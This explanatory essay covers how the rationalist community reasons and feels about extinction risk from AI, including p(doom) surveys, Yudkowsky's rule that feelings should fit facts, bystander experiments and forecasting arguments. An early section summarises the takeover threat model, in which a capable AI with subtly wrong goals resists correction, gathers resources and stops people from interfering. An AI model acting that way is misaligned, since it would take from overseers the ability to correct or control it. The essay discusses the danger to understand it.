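# Fear, Calm and Judgement in the Rationalist Community's Response to AI Risk

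## The community, the danger it fears and how its mood changed

The rationalist community is a loose network of people and groups that grew up around LessWrong, a website about reasoning more accurately. Many of its members believe that advanced artificial intelligence may kill everyone. They have argued for nearly two decades over how to feel about that danger, and critics inside and outside the community have asked whether fear distorts its judgement.

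The community began on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog started in 2006 by the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist. In 2009 Yudkowsky's essays moved to a new site, LessWrong, where readers know them as the Sequences. They discuss how people come to hold false beliefs and how they might hold fewer. Members still distinguish two skills that the essays teach: epistemic rationality, which means forming beliefs that match the evidence, and instrumental rationality, which means choosing what best serves one's goals. An emotion can fit the evidence and still hinder a person's goals, as when fear based on an accurate belief makes someone work less well.

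The community's borders are blurry, and its members dispute them, according to the encyclopedia article *Rationalist community*. Two organisations near its centre are in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Center for Applied Rationality teaches reasoning techniques, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, works on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Effective altruism, an overlapping movement that tries to find and do what helps others most, took its habit of reasoning in explicit probabilities and much of its interest in AI from the rationalists. Many people belong to all these groups, but others work on AI safety and have never read LessWrong, so a survey of safety researchers or effective altruists describes the rationalists only roughly.

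### Why many members expect a catastrophe

The argument that AI could cause human extinction starts from competition. Companies and governments are racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. Engineers train such systems instead of writing them line by line, and they have no reliable way to tell what goals a system has learned. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, gathers resources and stops people from interfering. A very capable system with slightly wrong goals would therefore have reason to resist correction, and people might fail to stop it. If AI also helps to design its successors, people would have less time to notice the problem. A respondent to the February 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* said, "I just don't see how humans retain control of something way more capable".

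One can accept this without thinking that current chatbots are plotting anything. Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Scribner also describes a separate route to disaster, in which people use powerful AI to make biological or chemical weapons.

Three terms recur in these discussions. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. P(doom) is a person's estimated probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe. Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a given level of ability. Rationalists treat a probability as a degree of belief, so they will assign one to an event that can happen only once.

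### From the first essays to the alarm of 2026

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay "Feeling Rational" set an early tone by defending strong emotion as a reasonable response to the truth. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022) reprints the passage in which Yudkowsky pictures the tens of billions of human deaths so far and what people might yet become, "all that darkness and all that light". The passage expresses deep grief but no sense that time is short. It was written when no computer program could hold an ordinary conversation.

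Around 2011 the community was growing and hopeful. LessWrong's reader survey received 166 responses in 2009 and 1,090 in 2011. Members hoped that people could train themselves out of their biases, and that a small group of clear thinkers might work out how to build a safe superintelligence before someone careless built an unsafe one. A safe one could cure ageing and end involuntary death, so the technology they feared was also the one they most wanted. Both hopes later looked less realistic, because psychologists failed to reproduce many of the findings that had made self-improvement look easy, and AI advanced through huge amounts of data and computing power, which favoured rich companies.

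The community's mood turned bleak in April 2022, when Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", a partly joking post that treated survival as unlikely. So many members responded with their own ways of facing doom that Scammell and DivineMango compiled a directory the same month. The members it lists disagreed about mood as much as about the odds of survival. Jeffrey Ladish objected that "dying with dignity" suggests a resigned patient, and wanted people to look for any remaining chances of winning. Zac Hatfield-Dodds listed concrete reasons for hope while calling the situation very scary. That December, at the Bay Area's Secular Solstice, a rationalist winter gathering, Clara Collier read aloud from C. S. Lewis's essay on how to live under the threat of the atomic bomb.

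By then, discussion of AI risk was spreading beyond the forums. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 the following March. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. People who had felt alone for years with a strange worry now heard it from the leaders of the companies building the technology.

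In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario with two endings, in one of which AI kills nearly everyone. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, reviewed its forecasts and reception a year later in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published the bestselling book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title became a slogan. Some in the community also pushed back against the alarm, including in the LessWrong essay *Consider chilling out in 2028*.

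Then the forecast dates moved closer. Kokotajlo's median estimate for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would sooner fire all its human software engineers than give up, had been late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In its next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group shortened the estimates slightly again and expressed somewhat more confidence in them. That summer Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and immediately announced a move into AI safety. Gowers recounts in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that Tsimerman saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed and feared that AI could kill everyone.

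The loudest week of warnings so far came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post had drawn 24 million views by the time Zeteo published *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), which collected similar warnings from staff at several laboratories. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

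That week may not show outsiders confirming what the rationalists had long believed, since laboratory safety teams have hired from the same circles for years and Christiano has written for LessWrong readers for much of his career. The survey that Sandle (2026) described in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, is better evidence of wider unease. More than half of the AI researchers who answered favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, though a researcher can want a slowdown without expecting extinction.

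### How far the estimates spread

The forum post *p(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% depending on who you ask* calls the division into doomers and optimists, common in public discussion, too simple. Recent estimates support this criticism, and they also differ in what they measure.

| Who | Estimate | Of what | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk, February 2026 | Median 25%; middle half 14–50%; range 5–95% | Extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 | *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* |
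| Robert Miles, AI safety educator | 90–99% | "Doom" | *p(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% depending on who you ask* |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "Doom" | Scribner |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | "Doom" | Scribner |
| Anthropic's head of alignment science | Over 10% | AI killing all humans within the next decade | Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math* |

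A person's p(doom) depends heavily on which event they count as doom. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, wrote in the discussion under the summit survey that AI takeover within ten years was about 35% likely. Shlegeris mostly agreed with a colleague, Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would lead to literal extinction about a quarter of the time. Together, these estimates imply a roughly 9% chance of extinction by that route. Shlegeris could honestly report either 35% or 9% as a p(doom). One summit attendee likewise put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humans would permanently lose control.

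The respondents also differ in what they fear. Of the 59, 43 wanted more effort against people using AI to seize power, a danger that remains even if the AI does exactly as its owners ask. On average, the respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing AI from taking over by itself.

Shendruk objects that p(doom) sounds scientific but has no data behind it, and Hinton agrees, calling such figures a gut feeling. A rationalist can reply that a degree of belief isn't meant to be a measured frequency. That is a fair defence of stating the number, but it gives nobody else a reason to adopt it. Selection bias is a further problem. The summit's organisers acknowledged that their sample leans towards people who already think the risk is worth devoting their careers to, and one critic in the discussion guessed that the invited circle represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject.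 Another commenter pointed to an earlier forecasting tournament in which AI specialists and forecasters with strong track records put the chance of extinction by 2100 anywhere from under one in a million to 37%, even after the lowest and highest 5% of answers were left out.

*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* reports that in 2021 safety researchers gave median estimates of 20% and 30% on two questions about the chance that AI would leave the future drastically worse than it could have been. The wording and the respondents differ from those of 2026, so the comparison is loose, but estimates near 25% were already normal in these circles before the bleak spring of 2022. The mood seems to have changed more than the typical estimate did, perhaps because a 25% chance of ruin feels different when it might arrive within ten years.

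The summit's median respondent gave even odds of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2033, with answers ranging from 2027 to 2045. The survey defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Those who expected it sooner tended to see more danger, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Forum readers also differed in *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, where the median year for AI to match human experts at intellectual tasks was 2035 among effective altruists and 2030 on LessWrong.

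Individual forecasters can be less certain than their headline dates suggest. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's 80% range for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195. Forecasters can also draw different conclusions from the same progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* contrasts Lifland, whose median for AGI was then about 2031, with Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, who had argued for timelines of several decades. Much of that gap comes from how far they trust test scores as a sign of real-world ability. People with short and long timelines predicted the scores about equally well.

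People who think extinction is unlikely can still care about preventing it. Gowers points out that cutting the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

### Fear and its relatives

The dispute is hard to follow without distinguishing between "fear", "anxiety" and "worry", which everyday speech uses almost interchangeably. Fear is a response to a threat taken to be present or definite, while anxiety is unease and watchfulness about an uncertain one. Suppose a researcher hears that a company will release a much stronger model next month. If the researcher is sure that the model will slip out of control, the response is fear. If the outcome seems open and the researcher keeps refreshing the news for signs of trouble, the response is anxiety. Worry is repeated thought about what might go wrong, and it can occur without a raised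 pulse. Dread is lasting fear of a large future harm, and it may persist for years with no particular release date in view.

Sustained concern means continuing to treat a danger as serious and to act on it, and it need not involve anxiety. Gowers, whose "anxiety of choice" had until recently been climate change, agreed to advise Tsimerman's new safety institute without sharing Tsimerman's level of alarm. The stakes were high and Gowers did not know how worried to be, which seemed reason enough to help. Equanimity is steadiness of mind in someone who still accepts the bad news. It does not include the reassurance a person gets from deciding that the news was false.

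The threat response is the body's preparation for immediate danger, such as a faster heartbeat and narrowed attention. Emergency mode means putting rest, hobbies, relationships or long-term plans on hold because a danger seems to require it. A person can enter emergency mode calmly, after a calculation, or have a threat response without entering emergency mode.

Philosophers call an emotion fitting when it represents its object correctly. Fear of a dog is fitting if the dog is dangerous and unfitting if it is harmless, whether or not the fear helps anyone stay safe.

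### Four questions in one dispute

When members argue about whether to be afraid of AI, they often run together four questions:

- Is the danger real?
- Is fear of it fitting?
- Does the fear help?
- Did fear produce the belief?

These three questions need different kinds of evidence. Facts about AI systems and the companies that build them bear on whether the danger is real. Laboratory studies of anxious people cannot settle that, but they do bear on whether fear helps. Whether fear produced the belief depends on how particular people came to hold it, and a frightened person may still have found good reasons for it.

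In "Here's the exit", a post that Scammell and DivineMango include in their directory, the LessWrong writer Valentine accepts that the risk from AI is real but says that people who panic about it are misperceiving their situation. Their bodies are mobilising for an emergency, although their survival does not depend on what they do in the next few minutes. Valentine also thinks that the panic wears people out, and that much of the community's talk about AI serves to cover emotional pain with intense thinking. New evidence that AI is dangerous would not refute these claims, because Valentine already accepts the danger.

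## The rule that feelings should fit the facts

Valentine thinks people can be right that AI is dangerous and still be wrong to panic about it. The community's best-known rule about emotion makes that position hard to state, because the rule is mainly a test of the belief behind a feeling. Yudkowsky set out the rule in "Feeling Rational" (*Overcoming Bias*, 26 April 2007).

In the essay, Yudkowsky argues against the stereotype that rational people are cold. He wrote that no theorem of probability theory requires a good reasoner to be expressionless. He then considers someone who believes that a goblin in the closet ties their shoelaces together. This person expects to find the laces tied, and that expectation is right or wrong. Anger at the goblin adds no further prediction, since a calm person with the same belief would expect the same knots. But the anger depends on the belief, so if there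 is no goblin, the anger is mistaken too.

Yudkowsky therefore calls an emotion irrational if it rests on a mistaken belief or, more exactly, on ways of thinking that tend to produce mistakes. An emotion that comes from true beliefs or sound thinking is rational, however strong it is. For example, someone who dreams that a dead brother is alive is happy until morning, because the happiness depends on a false belief. The sadness that follows is rational because the brother really is dead, and learning more facts would not change that.

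Beliefs should shape feelings in this way, but not the reverse, because a person's anger or calm is no evidence of what is in the closet. The summary that badger (2011) reposted in *[SEQ RERUN] Feeling Rational* limits this to events that do not depend on one's emotions. The exception is sensible, since whether a person will finish a dull job by Friday depends partly on their mood.

The rule applies to calm as well as fear. In Yudkowsky's example, an iron approaches someone's face. If the person wrongly believes it is hot, their fear is a mistake, and if they wrongly believe it is cool, "the Way opposes your calm". "The Way" is Yudkowsky's name for the practice of rationality. The LessWrong Wiki's *Emotion* page quotes the example and advises people to embrace an emotion that suits the situation and suppress one only when it does not. The advice to suppress emotions goes further than the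 essay, in which Yudkowsky mostly expects a feeling to fade once the belief behind it has gone. But feelings can persist after that. One reader of the essay described learning to ski and freezing wherever the trail dropped out of sight, despite knowing that the fear was unfounded.

By this rule, a LessWrong member who thinks extinction is likely but feels nothing has as much to explain as one who thinks it very unlikely but loses sleep over it. Yudkowsky thought that people sometimes escape strong feelings by denying the facts behind them, so anyone who learns to stop denying facts should expect stronger feelings, which may be painful.

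In the iron example, whether fear is appropriate depends on the temperature of the iron, but under the definition it depends on how well the person thinks. A stage prop painted to glow like hot metal would frighten a careful person. That fear is rational by the definition, but philosophers who ask whether an emotion is fitting would call it unfitting because the prop is cold. The difference matters with AI because nobody can test the danger directly beforehand. People can check only their evidence and their reasoning, and someone who has simply caught the fear from anxious friends is being irrational by Yudkowsky's definition even if the friends are right. A danger is a chance of harm, so humanity's survival would not prove that the fear had been a mistake, just as surviving Russian roulette does not prove that the game was safe.

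### Early objections

Robin Hanson agreed in the comments that strong emotions can be appropriate, but saw wisdom in the usual expectation that stronger feelings come with more bias. Hanson wrote that people needed better cues for telling the more biased emotions from the less biased ones. The rule still holds if Hanson is right, but it is harder to apply, because a feeling may bias the person who has to check whether it rests on sound thinking. If two researchers read the same paper on deceptive AI and one comes away with a pounding heart, Hanson's point gives a bystander some reason to discount that researcher's estimate. It isn't a strong reason, because finding good evidence of danger would also make a heart pound.

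Another commenter called the essay naive about the brain. Citing neuroscientists such as Antonio Damasio and Joseph LeDoux, the commenter argued that people cannot form judgements about the world at all without emotional responses, so it makes no sense to put belief first and feeling second. Yudkowsky replied that "first" referred to the order of justification, whatever order the brain works in. He accepted that emotion may help someone to see what is true, but said that how much a person wants something to be true has no bearing on whether it is.

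A further objection was that beliefs alone do not determine feelings. News that a brother is alive brings joy, unless he is a serial killer who has just escaped from prison. Two people may both put the chance of extinction at 25%, but one may dread it more because of small children or an anxious temperament. The rule can be used to criticise the 25% estimate, but it offers much less basis for criticising the temperament.

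### Anger that is really hunger

Eighteen years later, in *Generalized Hangriness* (johnswentworth, 2025), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth tried to describe the attitude to emotion that rationalists generally share. He starts from the word "hangry". A hungry person snaps at someone who seems inconsiderate, then eats, and the offence seems less serious. Wentworth treats the anger as a claim that other people are behaving badly, and the claim is largely false. But the anger is still informative, because it comes from a need for food.

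Wentworth applies this to emotions in general. Wentworth recommends asking whether the claim behind a feeling is true, then asking separately what the feeling's presence reveals. In one example, a programmer is furious at a software library after struggling with it for three hours. Its documentation may well be bad, but the fury comes mostly from tiredness. Wentworth says the source of a feeling is quite often a fear, commonly of other people's disapproval.

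The method also applies to dread about AI, though less neatly. Someone who reads a grim forecast at two in the morning may feel certain that everyone they love will die within three years. If the certainty has gone after a night's sleep, tiredness probably caused some of it. A person can test for hunger by eating, but no test that simple exists for a dread that has lasted two years, which may come partly from evidence and partly from loneliness or from living among people who talk about little else. Even if tiredness or loneliness explains some of the dread, the forecast may still be right.

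Wentworth thinks the idea is most useful between people. The word "hangry" lets a person suggest lunch to an angry friend without seeming to dismiss the anger, provided they make it clear that they might be wrong. A commenter, AfricanRationalist, warned that people could use the suggestion to silence an opponent, and could start to confuse being hangry with being wrong. Telling a frightened colleague to get some rest could likewise be a way to help them or a way to silence them.

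Commenters on *Generalized Hangriness* disputed both its account of the community and its theory. Czynski had not found the attitude to be especially common, or a norm, among rationalists. J Bostock doubted that it was as rare outside the community as the post implied, and mentioned a partner with no interest in rationalism who regularly traces bad moods to their causes. Wentworth conceded that the attitude itself is not rare, but said it is rare for everyone in a group to know that everyone else accepts it. These are all impressions, so the post is better evidence of what one prominent member recommends than of what rationalists do.

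The theoretical dispute was about whether emotions contain claims. NoNamesAreReal argued that a cry of rage is neither true nor false, and that only a statement such as "the cause of my anger is X" can be either. Nate Wilcox objected that emotions probably evolved long before language. Kaj Sotala answered that a parent who sees a giant spider land on a child expects, without words, that the child will be harmed, and that this expectation is already an implicit claim.

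A follow-up post eleven days later argued instead that when an emotion leads to a false belief, the fault usually lies in how the person interpreted the emotion. It described an emotion as a bodily signal that redirects energy and attention, and said that people interpret this signal very quickly, through habits learned from their culture. It also suggested that many people fail to deal with threats from AI and climate change because the problems are too frightening to think about. If that is right, fear can lower an estimate of danger as well as raise it, so a low P(doom) needs as much scrutiny as a high one.

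StartAtTheEnd doubted that rationalists would be consistent enough to correct happiness that rested on a mistake. Said Achmiz was willing to correct it, and gave as examples love for someone abusive, pride in shameful conduct and the expectation of success when failure is nearly certain. Yudkowsky's remark about calm had already committed the community to that answer. Someone who feels cheerful about AI because they have never looked into it is like the person who thinks the hot iron is cool.

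Tailcalled's complaint was more basic: the whole approach makes emotions subordinate to reason. According to Tailcalled, many critics of rationalist attitudes see reasoning as a way to work out compromises between emotions, and they would not accept using it to dismiss one of them.

### When a fitting feeling does harm

Yudkowsky's rule concerns truth, and a person may reasonably care about more than that. The LessWrong post *Feeling (instrumentally) Rational* argues that the original essay makes a category mistake, because epistemic rationality is a property of beliefs and no theorem shows that anyone should be sad when their prospects get worse. According to the post, emotions can be rational only instrumentally, by helping people reach their goals. Its example is sadness about a high P(doom), which can make a person less productive at reducing the danger and tempt them to deceive themselves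 into a lower estimate.

The temptation is the more serious problem, because it lets an accurate belief produce a feeling that then distorts the belief. One reply argued the reverse, that people who avoid looking at how high P(doom) is because they do not want to be sad end up working on things that do nothing to lower it. Another reader objected that instrumental rationality is about choices and that nobody chooses their emotions. That seems too strong, because although people cannot switch a feeling off, they can make choices that affect it, such as whether to reread the forecasts before bed.

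Another reader thought the dispute was only about who gets to use the word "rational". It largely is, and philosophers have found it useful to have separate words for its different senses. Envy of a friend, for example, is accurate if the friend has something good that the envious person lacks. It may also be imprudent, since the friend might notice and become less generous, and it may be a vice. In 2000 the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson gave the name "moralistic fallacy" to the inference that an emotion is inaccurate because it is wrong to feel. A review of their later book, *Rational Sentimentalism*, uses the example of a racist joke, which might be funny even though there are moral reasons not to be amused.

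A similar fallacy appears in arguments about AI dread. Even if dread is exhausting people, that does not show that it misrepresents the danger. Someone who concludes that they ought to stay frightened because the danger is real makes the reverse mistake. Valentine's case against panic involves both standards. The argument that panic wears people out concerns its usefulness, while the argument that their bodies are preparing for an emergency in the next few minutes concerns its fit, because a feeling can get the timing of a danger wrong even when the person's stated beliefs about it are correct.

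A feeling can also stop being useful while it still fits the facts. An earlier LessWrong post on the same ambiguity gives the example of a student worried about failing an exam. The worry is useful because it prompts them to study. Once they are studying, they can let the worry go without changing their mind about the exam. Soares has gone further and advised people to detach their mood from the state of the world altogether.

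Patricia Greenspan, a philosopher who has worked on the rationality of emotion for decades, also argues for a looser rule, in which evidence can permit a feeling without requiring it. When a person is waiting for the result of a medical test, some worry is reasonable, even without grounds for real agitation. So is hope, and so is not thinking about the matter. Terror would be irrational, because nothing in the evidence justifies attending to the bad outcome that intensely. The standard for belief is stricter, because the same evidence cannot warrant two conflicting estimates of the same risk, whereas worry and hope can each be reasonable responses to different parts of that evidence.

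If Greenspan is right, two researchers who both put P(doom) at 25% can feel quite differently about it without either being wrong. The example of the hot iron is too extreme to show this. Nobody could reasonably be calm about hot metal an inch from their face, but a wider range of feelings is reasonable when the threat is a one-in-four chance of disaster at some unknown date.

### How much fear fits a half-percent risk

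An emotion can also be the right kind but the wrong strength. D'Arms and Jacobson treat proportion as part of fit, so mild irritation may suit a late train while fury may not. Rationalists put numbers on their beliefs, so one can apply the rule to a belief stated as a number.

Someone might put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% over the next 20 years and think the risk is the same in each year that humanity reaches. If the yearly risk is *p*, the chance of surviving all 20 years is (1 − *p*)²⁰. Setting that equal to 0.9 gives *p* = 1 − 0.9^(1/20), which is about 0.53%, or one in 190.

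That is close to the risk of dying in the first year of life in the United States. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* for 2023 gives a newborn boy a 0.60% chance of dying within the year and a newborn girl a 0.51% chance. The risk then drops steeply and climbs back over several decades. It is about 0.01% a year at age ten. At 30 it is about 0.2% for men and 0.1% for women, and at 50 about 0.5% and 0.3%. For men of 70 it is more than 2%.

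Any risk from AI comes on top of these. It would roughly double the yearly risk of a man of 50 and add about a quarter to that of a man of 70, but it would multiply a ten-year-old's by about fifty. *Disability and Death Probability Tables for Insured Workers* (Maleh, Yaw and Bosley, 2026) gives an insured worker who turns 20 this year a 13% chance of dying before normal retirement age, which averages about 0.3% a year over 47 years. For a 20-year-old who believes the 10% figure, AI therefore adds a risk over the next 20 years about three-quarters as large as the risk from ordinary causes over a whole working life.

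Most people of 50 do not live in dread of dying this year, though they have their blood pressure checked and perhaps buy life insurance. If their calm fits a half-percent risk, then calm also fits an equal risk of one's own death from AI. A rationalist could answer that the calm is only habit. Many in the community regard ageing as a catastrophe that people have stopped noticing, and under Yudkowsky's rule a familiar calm must fit the facts just as an unfamiliar fear must. This answer is consistent, but it implies that dread of AI is fitting only if dread of heart disease is too, and few of the people who lose sleep over AI seem to lose sleep over heart disease.

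This calculation depends heavily on spreading the risk evenly over time. The head of alignment science at Anthropic put the risk at over 10% within a decade, which is at least 1% a year if spread evenly. Someone who expects the whole 10% to fall within three critical years faces a risk of about 3.5% in each of them, which is higher than a 70-year-old man's yearly risk of dying from all other causes. Short timelines can therefore justify more fear about the near future even if P(doom) stays the same.

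All of this counts only one person's death, but extinction would kill everyone else as well. With about eight billion people alive, a yearly risk of 0.53% means more than 40 million expected deaths a year, compared with roughly 60 million from all causes now. That figure is an average, since almost every year would add no deaths and one year would bring them all. A person who dies at 50 can usually expect their children to live on and other people to finish what they started. Extinction would take away both of those consolations and every later generation, and the average doesn't count these losses. A mortality table can't show that someone is wrong to fear AI more than an equally probable heart attack, because the two events have only the person's own death in common.

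But no feeling can grow in proportion to such numbers. For many people, losing one person they love is close to the most they can bear, and nobody can grieve eight billion times as much. Yudkowsky admitted this in the essay, writing of the tens of billions of deaths in human history that "I can never truly understand it". A rule of strict proportion would also apply to the more than 150,000 people who die every day. Anyone whose grief matched that total would have been overwhelmed long before they heard of AI, and the news about AI could hardly have made them feel worse.

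The rule can still require people to fear dangerous things, not to fear harmless ones, and generally to worry more about greater dangers, within the limits of human feeling. Beyond those limits, people have to take account of the probabilities in their decisions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has written about how far people's gut feelings can lag behind their beliefs. This lag matters less if they still act on those beliefs. Someone whose estimate of the chance of disaster rises from 10% to 20% need not become twice as afraid, but they do have reason to reconsider how much time and money they give to preventing it.

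## The case for sustained concern

People can act on a belief without feeling it, but many don't. Some rationalist writers think people usually make this mistake about AI, noticing the danger but carrying on because everyone else looks calm. These writers want people to take the danger seriously now, before it feels real. They base part of their case on an experiment in which people were less likely to report smoke filling a room when others there stayed calm.

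### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. When three students sat together, someone reported the smoke in only 38% of the groups. When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10% of the students reported it. The LessWrong essay *Bystander Apathy* includes these results.

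If each member of a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, at least one would have reported it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). The observed 38% is therefore worse than it looks next to the 75% for students alone. Latané and Darley ran only eight of these groups, so the true rate could be well above or below 38%, but if it were 98%, chance alone would almost never produce five silent groups out of eight.

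The students who stayed said they had decided there was no fire, not that they had been hiding their fear. Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, quotes the original report of their explanations in *Beyond fire alarms*. Some took the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly, and carried on with the questionnaire. Nearly all said they had paid little attention to the others in the room.

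Later researchers have mostly found the same pattern. *Bystander Effect*, by Barleben and O'Mahony, cites a 1981 review in which people helped more often when alone than in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75% helped when alone and fewer than 53% in groups. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly modest effect.

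The bystander effect can almost disappear when the danger is obvious. *The Psychologist* described an experiment in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, against 6% of those who had company. When he was large and brutish, 44% of those who were alone and 40% of those who had company went to help. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites CCTV research from three countries in which at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten violent incidents.

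AI is more like the smoke than the brute, because experts disagree about what today's systems show. The presence of other people seems to discourage action most when the danger is ambiguous in this way. But the students had only a few minutes, while people have been arguing about AI for years.

### Waiting for an alarm

Yudkowsky used the experiment in his 2017 essay *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*. He was responding to researchers who thought AGI was too distant for useful safety work and proposed waiting until it was closer. He argued that no sign would ever make it clear to everyone that the time had come.

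Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but that it gets people to leave because it creates common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He thought that people who hesitate when they see smoke mistake their fear of embarrassment for doubt about the fire.

Yudkowsky expected no such moment for AI because people can explain away each advance. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, part of what researchers learned was that chess was easier to automate than they had supposed. Even inventors can misjudge how close a technology is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years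 before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky chose cases in which the sceptics were wrong, and he acknowledged that people had also said "fifty years" when it was true. The cases show that a technology can feel remote when it is close, but they do not show that AGI was close in 2017.

The essay also contains a test for people who say they are too uncertain to act. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a certain number of years imagines that everyone on Earth shares that estimate and agrees on how to respond. If their hesitation disappears, it had little to do with uncertainty about when AGI will arrive.

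Grace agreed with about half of the essay but thought it was wrong about alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm rang as well, and people sitting with actors still stayed put. A 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some diners had reportedly wanted to finish their meals despite the smoke and alarms. Grace suspects that alarms mostly help in other ways, by waking people up, giving nervous people something to point to besides their own fear, and letting an authority order everyone out.

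All of these can happen gradually, so Grace doubted that people had to choose between acting at once and waiting to die. She described a more ordinary process, in which one person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another agrees, and someone gets up to look. Concern about the ozone layer and early genetic engineering spread in much the same way, starting with a few worried scientists.

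Grace then considered the fear shame hypothesis, that people take too few precautions because they expect others to judge them for being afraid. She knew the feeling from wearing a heavy-duty respirator among people without one. But she thought it would feel similarly hard to wear a cape in public, or to see hundred-dollar bills falling past the window and walk out of a room where everyone else was filling in questionnaires. Nobody in those situations is hiding fear. People may simply dislike standing out, which Grace, using a friend's word, calls being "groupstruck". She also questioned whether the groups in the experiment were the ones making the mistake, since three people have more information between them than one and there was in fact no fire.

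The distinction matters a good deal for rationalists. If people are ashamed of fear itself, nearly everyone should be more concerned than they are, but if they are ashamed of standing out, whether they should be more or less concerned depends on the views of the people around them. Grace points out that once an issue has sides, people can win approval from their own side by sounding alarmed. At a dinner where every other guest expects a catastrophe by 2030, saying that things will probably be fine may be more embarrassing than sounding alarmed. A guest who knows about the smoke-filled room experiment then has a reason to distrust the other guests' alarm.

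Events since 2017 have partly supported both essays. Concern has spread in steps, as Grace's account would suggest, and the laboratory heads who signed the 2023 statement on extinction made it much more respectable. Yet no single event has settled the matter, and informed people still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Grace's practical advice holds up well under either account. She wanted people to voice slightly embarrassing worries, respond kindly to other people's, and discuss them in small groups. She also suggested choosing measurable danger signs in advance and agreeing what to do if they appeared, which would in effect create the missing alarm.

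### Alarm that a person can see coming

Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) argues that if people can already tell that future evidence will alarm them, their present estimate of the risk should reflect it. This case for more concern does not depend on embarrassment.

The underlying rule is that a person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose someone sees an 80% chance that the next few years will bring evidence that would put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 40%. They see a 20% chance of reassuring evidence that would put it at 5%. Their estimate today should be

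0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5% = 32% + 1% = 33%.

If they actually say 10%, their estimates are inconsistent. With the same two possible outcomes, 10% would be right only if they thought the alarming evidence was about 14% likely.

Even at 33%, this person will probably become more worried. An 80% chance that their estimate will rise by 7 points balances a 20% chance that it will fall by 28. People can therefore follow the rule and still predict which way they will probably change their minds, as long as they expect no change on average.

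Carlsmith had broken the rule himself. In an earlier report he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI exists. His figures therefore implied that, when faced with machines that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be 92% confident that humanity would survive them. He expected to feel far less confident than that, and soon afterwards he more than doubled his estimate of the risk.

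The rule puts tight limits on very low estimates, because the chance that a probability will ever rise tenfold can't be more than one in ten. Someone at 1% should be at least 90% sure that they will never reach 10%. A sceptic who would move that far after a worrying paper in a leading journal should ask how likely such a paper is. The limits also apply to people nearly certain of doom, so anyone at 99.99% should see less than a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

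The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel pointed out that someone who puts a risk at 10% and expects a decisive answer should see a 90% chance that the answer will be "no" and leave them less worried. A person at 10% who feels sure that the full facts would terrify them has made a mistake somewhere.

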